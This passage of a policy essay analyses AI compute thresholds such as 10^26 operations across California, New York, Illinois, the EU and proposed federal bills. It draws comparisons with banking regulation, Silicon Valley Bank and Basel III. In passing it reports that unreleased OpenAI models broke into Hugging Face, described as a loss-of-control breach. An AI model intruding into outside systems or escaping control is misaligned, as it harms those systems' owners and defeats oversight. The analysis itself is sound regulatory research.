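Copying a threshold makes models more likely to cluster just below it. If California, New York and Illinois all use 10^26, a developer that stays just below it escapes the duties in all three. If one of them used 3×10^25, the developer would have to cut its compute by about 70 percent to escape them all, and would probably accept the duties instead. Staying just below a shared threshold is the closest AI equivalent to banks buying AAA tranches because the rules made them cheap to hold, but it would affect only a narrow band of models.

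### AI regulators lose second opinions

Trouble spreads between banks partly through market prices, since one bank's forced sales reduce the value of what the others hold, though the evidence that shared rules made this worse comes mainly from models and simulations. Compute thresholds have no equivalent of this price effect, so if California misses one dangerous model, New York doesn't become more likely to miss another. AI failures can spread in other ways, such as when a distilled model inherits a flaw from its parent or hundreds of companies rely on the same model. But compute thresholds don't create those links, and setting different thresholds in each state wouldn't remove them.

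Copying can do harm in AI even without such spreading, because AI regulators watch the same models, while bank supervisors mostly watch different banks. Suppose three countries each supervise ten banks, and every bank has a 20 percent chance of failing. On average, six banks fail. If sharing a rule leaves each bank's own risk unchanged, it can make failures more likely to happen together, but it can't change that average.

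AI regulators mostly watch the same few developers. If each of three regulators misses 20 percent of dangerous models, all three miss the same 20 percent when their rules are identical, but under 1 percent escape all three when their misses are independent. Copying therefore increases the number of dangerous models that no regulator covers, whereas in banking it mainly affects how many failures happen at once. Copying also removes the chance that one AI regulator will catch a model another missed, and banking models of contagion are of little use for estimating how much that loss matters.

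### Silicon Valley Bank and its size threshold

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is a closer comparison than the 2008 crisis because it concerned a size threshold. SVB failed on 10 March 2023 with about $212 billion in assets. After the 2008 crisis, American law had required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised that figure to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve (the Fed) decide what to require of banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories, and SVB later entered the least strict.

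One of the stricter standards was Basel III's liquidity coverage ratio. It divides a bank's cash and easily sold assets by the cash the bank would expect to lose in a 30-day crisis, and the full rule requires at least 100 percent. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains that the 2019 rule excused banks in SVB's category unless they had at least $50 billion in short-term wholesale funding, which is borrowing that can disappear quickly. SVB reached that level in December 2022, but the rules gave it until the last quarter of 2023 to comply with even a reduced version of the requirement.

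The Basel Committee wrote the ratio for internationally active banks, so it is debatable whether the exemption broke the accord. But the exemption did depart from the EU's practice of applying the ratio to nearly all banks, and from the earlier American rule, which would have covered SVB from 2020 because the bank had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure.

In its review of April 2023, the Federal Reserve calculated how SVB would have done under different requirements.

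| Requirement | Did it apply when SVB failed? | Would SVB have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full liquidity coverage ratio | No | No (91% in December 2022, 83% in February 2023) |
| Reduced liquidity coverage ratio | Not until late 2023 | Yes (about 103% in both months) |
| Full net stable funding ratio, which looks a year ahead | No | Yes |
| Supplementary leverage ratio of 3% | No | Yes |
| Enough liquid assets for the bank's own 30-day stress test | Yes | No |

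SVB was below the full liquidity ratio requirement at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023, and in September it was at only 73 percent. Under the reduced requirement, its ratio stayed at about 102 or 103 percent throughout. American regulators had kept the Basel metric but loosened it so much that it would not have revealed the shortfall.

### Would the full rules have saved the bank?

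RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the Fed review's conclusion that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient. SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets to meet the full ratio in February. Customers withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. The extra assets would have covered about a tenth of the two days' total.

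Russo (2023), in *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, makes this the main argument against blaming the exemption. Russo, the Republican chief economist of a congressional committee, calculated that SVB would have needed a ratio of 200 percent, twice the full requirement, to pay out $142 billion. One outside estimate put SVB's actual ratio at 75 percent, and another put it at 75 or 101 percent, depending on the outflows assumed.

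Russo's other calculation is much weaker. By that estimate, meeting the full ratio would have reduced the risk of SVB running out of liquid assets by 0.6 percentage points. That is small, but it was most of the risk, which the model put at only 0.7 percent to begin with. The model also treated deposits as if they drifted randomly from quarter to quarter, which made a run like the real one practically impossible, so it can't show how much a rule would help in a run.

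The 200 percent argument depends on the run being just as large under the full rules. SVB's customers withdrew their deposits after it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities sales and tried to raise capital. The Fed's review suggests that a bank subject to the full rules might have managed its assets differently, and it would have had to publish its ratio every quarter. Publishing it could have pushed the bank to fix its problems sooner or started the run sooner. Meeting the full ratio also doesn't guarantee safety, since Credit Suisse reported that it did and still needed a rescue the same month.

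The failure of Silicon Valley Bank is some, though not strong, evidence against the idea that different rules are safer. The American rule differed from the norm by covering fewer banks, so it couldn't catch any bank that the standard rule would have missed. Similarly, a compute threshold set higher than everyone else's can't catch any model that the others miss. The case is less informative about rules that differ by covering something new.

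### Where supervisors looked

SVB offers better evidence on supervisors' attention. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* explains that the Fed organized most of its supervision by asset size. While SVB had less than $100 billion in assets, about eight people supervised it, generally from pools of examiners for regional and community banks. Their standard measure for banks of that size, the share of funding from "core" deposits, made SVB look stable even though its deposits were concentrated in large, uninsured accounts whose owners could withdraw them at any moment.

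When SVB's assets passed $100 billion in 2021, a new team of about 20 supervisors took over, but the old ratings made the bank look sound and were hard to downgrade. From July 2022, SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress test, breaching a rule already in force, and supervisors accepted the shortfall as an "operational" matter. A second supervisor is of limited use if it doesn't act on the problems it sees. California's bank regulator also supervised SVB, but neither authority made the bank fix its problems in time.

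American officials still disagree about whether the lighter rules caused these delays. The 2023 review listed the lighter rules as one of four causes of the bank's failure, along with its management and two failings by supervisors. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the Fed prepared that review under extreme time pressure, and regards a later report by the Fed's inspector general as more independent. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, disputed the review within weeks and defended lighter rules for banks with less than $250 billion in assets, according to Central Banking's *Fed's Bowman defends regulatory 'tailoring'*.

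In September 2026 Bowman, by then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, announced the first findings of an outside review. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that the review concluded staff knew or should have known of the weaknesses by March 2022. The review blamed a culture in which examiners felt safer doing nothing than acting wrongly, and found that the lighter rules hadn't caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to rewrite history and prepare for more deregulation. The first findings add little that outsiders can check. The Fed hasn't published the full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the first instalment as an assessment of three earlier government reviews.

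This effect has a clear counterpart in AI, where it may be stronger than in banking. Even before the full rules applied, SVB sent the Fed monthly liquidity data, and it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed. Under SB 53, by contrast, California may receive no report on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Three states with the same threshold will receive reports on the same models and may receive none on the others. SVB's failure shows that a size threshold can misdirect supervisors, but it can't show that sharing a threshold makes this worse, because the Fed used its own size categories.

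### Basel III added a different measure

The Basel Committee responded to the 2008 crisis by keeping the common framework and adding to it. Basel III introduced an internationally agreed leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total exposure, without risk weights. The minimum is 3 percent. A bank must meet both this requirement and the risk-weighted one.

The table compares two simplified banks to show why the combination helps. It uses one measure of capital for both ratios, although the real rules use slightly different ones.

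| Bank's assets | Capital | Risk-weighted ratio (minimum 8%) | Leverage ratio (minimum 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of AAA tranches, weighted at 20% | 8 | 8%, meets it | 1.6%, fails |
| 100 of corporate loans, weighted at 100% | 5 | 5%, fails | 5%, meets it |

The leverage ratio catches the first bank, which has relied on a risk weight that may be too low, and would require it to hold 15 of capital instead of 8. The risk-weighted ratio catches the second bank, which has too little capital for its risks. Setting a different minimum risk-weighted ratio in each country would not have had this effect, because the AAA tranches would still have looked safe everywhere.

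Basel III's final version, agreed in 2017, also set a floor on the results of banks' internal models. A bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standardized approach would give. If that approach gives 100 and the bank's own model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5, and its capital requirement at 8 percent rises from 4 to 5.8. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, though it doesn't make the model more accurate.

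These changes left every country with the same set of measures, so regulators could still all miss a bank whose problem those measures didn't cover. SVB would have met the 3 percent leverage ratio. Under the full rules it would also have had to subtract unrealized losses on some of its securities, but its main capital ratio would have fallen only from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the minimum. Its immediate danger was a run by uninsured depositors, which neither ratio measures.

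Basel III weakens the case for choosing between common rules and varied ones, because regulators can share a framework whose measures err in different ways. An AI law could likewise keep a common compute threshold and add other triggers, as long as meeting any one of these tests was enough to bring a model under the law.

### Simple and complex measures

In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) tested whether the leverage ratio or the risk-weighted ratio better identified banks that later failed. They studied about 100 banks worldwide, each with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. During the crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. The failed banks had started with leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted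 ratios did not differ significantly.

Haldane and Madouros repeated the test on about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. This time the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio didn't. They offered two explanations. Complex measures may work better for simple banks, or the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value in the United States because banks there already had to meet a minimum. A bank that must limit its total assets has a reason to choose riskier ones, and the leverage ratio doesn't measure that risk.

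The second explanation would be bad news for AI, because training compute is also a simple measure, much closer to the leverage ratio than to a bank's internal model. If simple measures lose predictive value once regulators rely on them, compute may track danger less well after a threshold becomes law than it did in earlier data. Another experiment by Haldane and Madouros gives this explanation some indirect support.

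They built a model from several indicators of capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, and fitted it to random samples of the American banks. When fitted to 100 banks, it predicted failures among the other banks less accurately than assuming an average failure rate. With 1,000 banks it beat the average, but a single liquidity indicator did better still. This counts against the idea that complex measures work better for simple banks, although the experiment didn't compare the two capital ratios directly. AI regulators have far fewer documented cases to learn from, so a score combining compute, users and test results could easily fit the few known cases and miss the next one.

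Later research supports the main result for large banks but qualifies it for others. Yang, in *Predicting bank failures*, studied 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that the leverage ratio predicted failure better than the risk-weighted ratio for large banks, while both mattered for small ones. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2012), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, found that the risk-weighted ratio predicted better for some banks. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), in *The more the merrier?*, tested simple thresholds for capital and liquidity, alone and in combination, on data from 2005 and 2006. Their results favour a small set of different measures over any single one, which is closer to Basel III's approach than to a preference for simplicity alone.

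This evidence comes largely from one crisis, and the large-bank result rests on only 37 failures. Haldane and Madouros estimated that a leverage ratio of about 4 percent would have best balanced misses against false alarms, and that the largest banks would have needed more than 7 percent to guard against failure. They could calculate those figures because they knew which banks had failed. Legislators who chose a threshold of 10^26 operations had no comparable list of dangerous models.

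### Evidence that would test the comparison for AI

If the incentive argument is right and developers are avoiding California's duties, an unusual number of models since January 2026 should have totals just below 10^26. Outside estimates are too rough to test this, because an error of even 10 percent would hide the difference between 9.9×10^25 and 1.02×10^26. Researchers would need developers to disclose exact totals, including for models the law doesn't cover. McCandlish said most of Anthropic's 2026 models were below the threshold, but that could be because the company was staying below it on purpose or because it had become more efficient.

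A version of Haldane and Madouros's test for AI would need a list of models involved in serious incidents and a group of similar models that were not. For each model, researchers would record what regulators could have known beforehand, such as training compute, number of users, the developer's revenue and results on capability tests. They could then count how many of the models involved in incidents each measure would have identified, alone and in pairs. The list would have to include small models and little-known developers, because a list of only the incidents that large companies reported would make compute and revenue look like better predictors than they are.

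Measuring the value of second opinions would require a different experiment, similar to the Basel Committee's exercises with hypothetical portfolios. Several regulators would receive the same set of models, including some with dangerous abilities known to the organizers, and each would apply its own scope rule and tests without consulting the others. The organizers would count how often the regulators missed the same dangerous models. If regulators with different rules still missed mostly the same ones, states would lose little by copying each other's rules. If each regulator caught models that the others missed, the results would show how many of those models would be missed under a common rule.

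## What do states gain by using the same threshold?

New York gave up coverage of some distilled models when it replaced its own scope rule with California's, but Governor Hochul presented the match as a benefit. Supporters of harmonization make six main arguments for this kind of copying, whether by American states or by countries. A shared threshold could lower developers' costs, stop them from moving to wherever the rules are weakest, and help regulators compare what they learn. It could also spare small governments a difficult calculation, provide a measurable quantity for a treaty, and protect state laws from opponents in Congress. Several of these benefits require only common definitions and a common way of counting compute, not the same number.

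### Lower costs for developers

If every law uses 10^26 operations and counts them the same way, a developer can find out with one calculation which of its models the laws cover. The technology industry considers differing laws very costly. *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by the technology trade group CCIA, estimates what the federal government would gain through 2035 if Congress overrode (preempted) state AI laws.

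About $39 billion of the total comes from cheaper government contracts. CCIA starts with $1.3 trillion of spending on professional services over ten years and a survey result that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive. It then assumes that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20 percent:

0.15 × 0.20 × $1.3 trillion = $39 billion

The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. CCIA calculates it by applying the usual federal tax share of 17.3 percent to a forecast that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. It credits the whole gain to preemption, which would be right only if AI added nothing to the economy under state laws. If preemption accounted for a tenth of the gain, the extra revenue would be about $56 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the total rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

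The estimate has little to do with compute thresholds. CCIA counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but its data were last updated on 10 July, before Newsom signed SB 53 and Hochul signed the RAISE Act, so the count includes none of the three frontier laws. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a finding that 65 percent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. But small businesses mostly use AI, and almost none will ever train a model with 10^26 operations.

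Neither source separates the cost of finding out whether a law applies from that of obeying it. An invented example shows why the difference matters. A developer has ten models, with three above 10^26 operations and five between 10^25 and 10^26. Counting a model's compute costs $20,000 under each counting rule, and complying costs $2 million for each covered model. The same compliance work satisfies two laws unless their duties differ.

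| The two laws | Counting ($ million) | Duties ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 10^26, with the same counting rule and duties | 0.2 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Both at 10^26, with different counting rules | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Both at 10^26, with duties that each need separate work | 0.2 | 12 | 12.2 |
| One at 10^26 and one at 10^25, otherwise the same | 0.2 | 16 | 16.2 |
| Both at 10^25, otherwise the same | 0.2 | 16 | 16.2 |

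The last two rows are equal because once the developer has a total for each model, comparing it with a second threshold costs nothing. The extra $10 million pays for safety work on five more models. Harmonizing at 10^26 would save that money because those models would no longer be covered. Harmonizing at 10^25 would save nothing, so a developer that asks for a common threshold is usually asking for a higher one.

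Existing AI laws already have much in common, which limits duplicate work. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks and found that all of them have developers write and publish a safety framework, assess risks and reduce them, so one document could serve for most. Identical thresholds would not remove the differences that remain. A company must keep its records for ten years under the EU's AI Act, while under the other frameworks the period is generally the life of the model plus five years. The EU's code of practice also has its own reporting deadlines, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for harm to someone's health.

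Laws that share a compute threshold can still cover different developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, copies the 10^26 figure but defines large developers differently. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a large developer needs revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $800 million of such spending would be large in California but not under the federal bill, while one with $100 million in revenue and $1.5 billion of spending would be large only under the federal bill.

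A state gets most of the savings from a compute threshold whether or not its neighbours use the same one. Transformer's opinion article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would ruin many start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on harmless models. Any sensible threshold avoids that expense.

### Can developers move to the laxest place?

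If laws apply where a company trains its models, a developer might move from a country with a threshold of 10^25 to one with a threshold of 10^27. Governments that fear losing the industry might then raise their own thresholds. But many laws apply where a company sells its models, and a developer can't avoid those by moving its data centre.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines how EU rules spread to other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and it takes two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies also sell their EU-compliant version elsewhere, because making two versions would cost more. In the *de jure* form, other governments adopt similar laws. The *de facto* form is more likely if the EU market is too large to abandon, its rules are stricter than others, regulators can enforce them, and customers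 will accept some loss of quality or a higher price. It also depends on how early in development the two versions would have to separate.

Siegmann and Anderljung wrote about the original proposal for the AI Act, which had no compute threshold. They still expected it to have some effect on foundation models, because developers would want products built on their models to meet EU requirements.

Suppose a developer trains the hacking model, with its 5×10^25 operations, in a country that has no AI law. If the developer offers the model to European customers, the EU's threshold still covers it. The developer can avoid the duties only by giving up those customers. If the duties cost $5 million a year, the developer will stay for $500 million in annual European profit but may leave if that profit is only $2 million. Large developers are therefore less likely than small ones to leave the EU market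 to avoid the duties.

A developer that retrains the model for Europe will probably sell the same version elsewhere, so the de facto Brussels effect could make the model safer for Californians. But the developer can send its reports to the EU's AI Office alone, in which case California's regulators would learn nothing about the model.

Lax jurisdictions are a more serious worry for models that nobody sells. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research can run it wherever the rules are weakest, and the size of the European market gives it no reason not to. It is also unsettled whether EU law covered the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

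Even then, countries need only agree on a maximum threshold. If every country set its threshold at 10^26 or lower, a developer planning a model above 10^26 could not avoid regulation by moving, and a country that chose 10^25 would not weaken the arrangement. Agreement among a few jurisdictions achieves much less. California, New York and Illinois can remove any reason for developers to move from one to another, but most other states have no frontier AI law.

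South Korea and three US states also adopted the American threshold of 10^26, even though it was looser than the EU's. Siegmann and Anderljung's argument would not have suggested this. They thought a "Washington effect" unlikely because they didn't expect American rules to be stricter than the EU's. Companies can spread a strict rule by following it everywhere to save money, but a looser rule gives them nothing extra to do, so it can spread only if lawmakers copy it.

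### Comparing reports and accepting evaluations

Incidents involving frontier models are rare, so regulators can learn more by combining their reports. Suppose the EU receives nine incident reports in a year and California receives two. The difference could mean that models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP cause many of the incidents, or only that the EU defines an incident more broadly, and the totals wouldn't show which.

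Common definitions would solve most of this problem without a common threshold. If both regulators defined an incident the same way, and each report gave the model's training compute under the same counting rule, EU officials could pick out their reports on models above 10^26 and compare them with California's two reports. They could do this because the EU's lower threshold gives them data on models on both sides of 10^26. California couldn't make a similar comparison for models between the two thresholds, since it has no right to those reports.

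A shared threshold would be less useful if regulators counted training compute differently. Two regulators could both publish figures on "models above 10^26" that cover different groups of models, much as banks under the Basel rules reported different risks for identical portfolios.

Regulators could also save work by accepting one another's evaluations. To do so, they need to know which abilities the evaluators tested, how hard the evaluators tried to bring those abilities out, and whether the developer was paying them. CSIS found no clear agreement on outside evaluation. Illinois requires it, while California asks developers only to disclose whether they used it. The EU's code of practice lets a developer skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already judged safe enough, or if it can't find a qualified expert. A shared threshold would settle which models need an evaluation,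 but regulators would still have to decide whether to trust one another's results.

Governments can also exchange findings without a common threshold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The FRONTIER Act would let a state attorney general opt in to receive federal incident reports, and the summary from Trahan's office includes no requirement that the state have its own frontier AI law.

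### Governments with few experts

A government that copies another's threshold avoids the work of setting its own. To set one properly, it would have to estimate how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model and revise the estimate as methods improve, and few governments have the staff to do this. Even CAISI had an appropriation of only $15 million, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), which proposed raising it to $100 million a year.

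Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, gives the most detailed account of what American states lack. Illinois will require developers to hire auditors who follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but its law gives no agency explicit authority to write detailed rules. Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least troublesome, because developers choose and pay them. A federal agency could license auditors and police their conflicts of interest. Bullock also points out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and that the state has no realistic way to make the company give more detail.

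Copying a threshold doesn't help with these weaknesses, because they concern the duties. New York uses the same 10^26 threshold as California but still needs people who can tell a serious safety framework from an empty one.

Copying a threshold also spares a small government the work of analysis, but only if someone else has done it. If the EU published a careful study of which abilities appear at which amounts of compute, a country with three AI specialists could sensibly rely on it. There was no published study for 10^26, so governments that copied the figure got no analysis with it. They would gain more from sharing test results and incident reports, which they could use even if they chose different thresholds.

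Bullock's evidence is about American states, which can hope for help from the federal government. A small country has no such help, so it probably has a better case for borrowing a threshold.

### A treaty needs something to measure

Countries that sign an agreement on frontier AI will want to know whether the others are keeping it. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed jurisdictional certification, in which an international organization would certify countries, rather than companies or individual AI projects, if their AI regulation met common standards. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to those countries. These trade restrictions would give governments an economic reason to regulate their own developers.

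*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a similar arrangement based on compute. An international agency would harmonize and monitor national rules, and only countries that complied could import the most advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, whereas each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of nuclear technology, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

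Inspectors could also check what the chips are doing without seeing anybody's data. In one proposed method, they send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors can't measure how dangerous a model is this way, and capability tests require access to the model, which the developer might hide.

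This is the best argument for sharing a metric and a counting rule. The case for sharing an exact threshold is weaker, because a treaty, like an agreement against lax jurisdictions, could set a maximum and certify any country at or below it.

The maximum would be hard to choose. Reaching 10^26 operations in a year would take 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, which would be difficult to hide, whereas reaching 10^24 would take only 100, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Inspectors can therefore enforce only a high threshold, but better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed to train a dangerous model. The proposal for an international agency acknowledges that the plan would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites. The efficiency estimates for 2026 suggest that this algorithmic improvement is already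 happening, at least in part.

### Does matching protect state laws from Congress?

Opponents of state AI laws often complain of a "patchwork" of conflicting rules. That complaint is much weaker if the states' laws are the same, and Congress then has less reason to override them. New York's alignment with California fits a strategy of avoiding a federal override, and the federal dispute since 2025 gives some evidence of whether that strategy works.

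On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Broadband Breakfast reports that the order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

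In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using or deploying them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock found that the draft took some of its transparency provisions almost word for word from SB 53. Bullock would have accepted a bill that replaced the three state frontier laws with equivalent federal ones, but expected courts to read this one more broadly. As written, Bullock judged it harmful on balance.

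The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office listed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targeted. The laws' similarity did not protect them, and it may have made them easier to replace, since Congress could copy one text and cover all three.

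Similarity did help the content of the state laws survive. The FRONTIER Act kept the 10^26 threshold and California's casualty and damage limits for catastrophic risk. It also includes a yearly independent audit, which only Illinois had enacted, so a provision can reach a federal bill without being common among the states. The bill's summary lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without SB 53's condition that someone die or be injured. If the text matches the summary, OpenAI might have had to report the July breach.

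But the July version would have made the threshold much harder to lower. The summary describes a Commerce Department official's power to raise the compute threshold by rule but mentions no power to lower it. If evidence showed that models trained with 3×10^25 operations could disable a hospital network, California probably couldn't have extended its duties to them, because those would have been new obligations. Only Congress could have acted. Commerce also couldn't have used the bill's emergency power to suspend a dangerous model trained with 5×10^25 operations, because that power applies only to frontier models.

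On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. California could then lower its threshold to 10^25 while the federal threshold stayed at 10^26. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it isn't clear who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that negotiators on a separate Senate draft wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while overriding state AI laws. None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and expects that the elections could bring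 a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The federal threshold is also undecided, and David Sacks and others are already arguing about a proposal for 10^25.

States that took a different approach have not obviously done worse. In May 2026, CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI law, saying it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but Lamont signed it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote came before New York had adopted California's text. Using the same threshold may still have made the three frontier laws easier to defend, but the votes and the elections seem to have mattered more.

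### Which arguments need the same number?

| Argument | What governments have to share | Would a lower threshold in one place undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower costs | Counting rules and duties | Only if the aim is to cover fewer models |
| No lax jurisdictions | A maximum threshold | No |
| Comparable reports and evaluations | Counting rules, incident definitions and test methods | No |
| Governments with few experts | Analysis and test results | No |
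| International agreement | A metric, a counting rule and a maximum threshold | No |
| Protection from Congress | Laws that look alike | Possibly |

The political argument is the strongest one for using an identical number, because appearances matter in politics. Anyone can see that two laws both use 10^26, but few people besides lawyers would notice that one counts synthetic data and the other doesn't. The practical benefits depend more on sharing a counting rule, which so far only the three American states do.

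## What do states gain by keeping different rules?

If states use different rules, one law may cover a dangerous model that another leaves out. Officials can also compare the rules over several years and find out which works better. People who favour varied rules often make both arguments at once, but the first benefit requires only that the rules miss different models, while the second requires somebody to collect the results and compare them.

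### Landau's case for duplication

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlap between agencies, which administrators often treat as waste, can make a government more reliable. The article opens with an emergency landing that Landau lived through as a passenger. The rudder had malfunctioned, but the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft, because an airliner has several ways of doing the same job, which is what makes it reliable.

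Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military purchasing, quotes Landau citing the mathematician John von Neumann's result that enough unreliable parts can form a system as reliable as its designer wants. Each spare part adds a fixed cost but multiplies the chance of total failure by a fraction. Without spares, a production line with 100 steps that each work 99 percent of the time works only 37 percent of the time.

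AI regulation involves a chain of steps too. Suppose a regulator stops a dangerous model only if the developer notices the danger, the developer reports it accurately, an official reads the report, the official recognizes how serious it is, and the agency intervenes. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance of stopping the model is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

A second regulator with a completely separate chain would raise this to 1 − 0.41², or 83 percent. But two AI regulators usually depend on the same developer for the first two steps. The result is then

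0.9² × (1 − 0.271²) = 0.75

where 0.271 is the chance that one regulator fails at any of its own three steps. However many regulators join, the figure can't exceed 81 percent, the chance that the developer does both of its steps correctly.

Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes another of Landau's arguments, that any plan becomes an experiment once an organization puts it into effect. Without a competing plan, the organization has nothing to compare its results with and may never discover a mistake. The blog gives the example of space launches, for which the US military was paying more than $400 million each on average. It became clear how overpriced they were only when SpaceX built a rocket that cost less than $100 million to launch.

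Compute thresholds can hide mistakes in the same way. If every regulator leaves out models below 10^26 operations, none of them collects the reports that would show whether those models cause harm.

### Governing by experiment

The political economist Elinor Ostrom applied similar reasoning to climate change in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). In polycentric governance, several independent authorities have overlapping responsibilities. Cihon, Maas and Kemp summarize its main advantages in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). Authorities of different sizes can begin to have an effect in their own areas, try different policies, and learn from one another's experience.

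Keeping different rules does not guarantee that states will learn. Cihon and colleagues point out that separate trade agreements eventually merged into the World Trade Organization, but only after decades in which governments often did nothing or chose whichever forum suited them.

Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, describe a more organized version that they found in EU policy on subjects from medicines to maritime safety. They call it experimentalist governance, and it has four parts:

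1. Member states and EU institutions agree on a broad goal, such as healthy rivers, and on how to measure progress.
2. National or local authorities pursue the goal in whatever way they think best.
3. In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly and submit to a peer review that compares them with authorities that used other methods.
4. The participants revise the goal, the measures and the procedures.

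States that simply write different AI laws carry out only the second part. In *Experimentalist Governance* (2012), Sabel and Zeitlin suggest that the method suits international problems especially well, because there is no authority above the participants and conditions vary too much for uniform rules.

The effects of different rules are harder to compare in AI than in water policy. Each water authority has its own rivers, so a reviewer can often connect a better result with a different method. But a large AI developer sells the same model everywhere and has to obey all the laws at once. New York and California set different deadlines for reporting an incident, but a developer covered by both will probably send both states the same report by the earlier deadline, in which case nobody could tell which deadline works better.

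Researchers can compare scope rules more easily than duties, because they can apply several scope rules, including ones no state has enacted, to the same list of models. Learning how scope rules compare therefore doesn't strictly require different laws. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran (2011) makes a related recommendation that the US Congress encourage competing designs for a programme but discourage overlap in carrying them out. For AI, officials could try several scope rules on paper and enforce only one.

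A state has difficulty getting data on models that its own law leaves out. A jurisdiction with a wider rule routinely collects that data.

Learning which rule works better may also be slow. Suppose rule A misses 20 percent of dangerous models, rule B misses 40 percent, and their misses are independent. Only models that one rule catches and the other misses help show which rule is better. A alone catches 32 percent of dangerous models (0.8 × 0.4), and B alone catches 12 percent (0.2 × 0.6). Researchers would need about 80 dangerous models to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result in favour of A.

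If five were discovered each year, that would take 16 years, and efficiency gains would have made both rules obsolete long before then. If regulators also collected near misses and worrying test results, and so had 50 cases a year, it would take less than two years. In the meantime, two different rules would be catching models that one rule alone would have missed.

### Romano's plan for Basel

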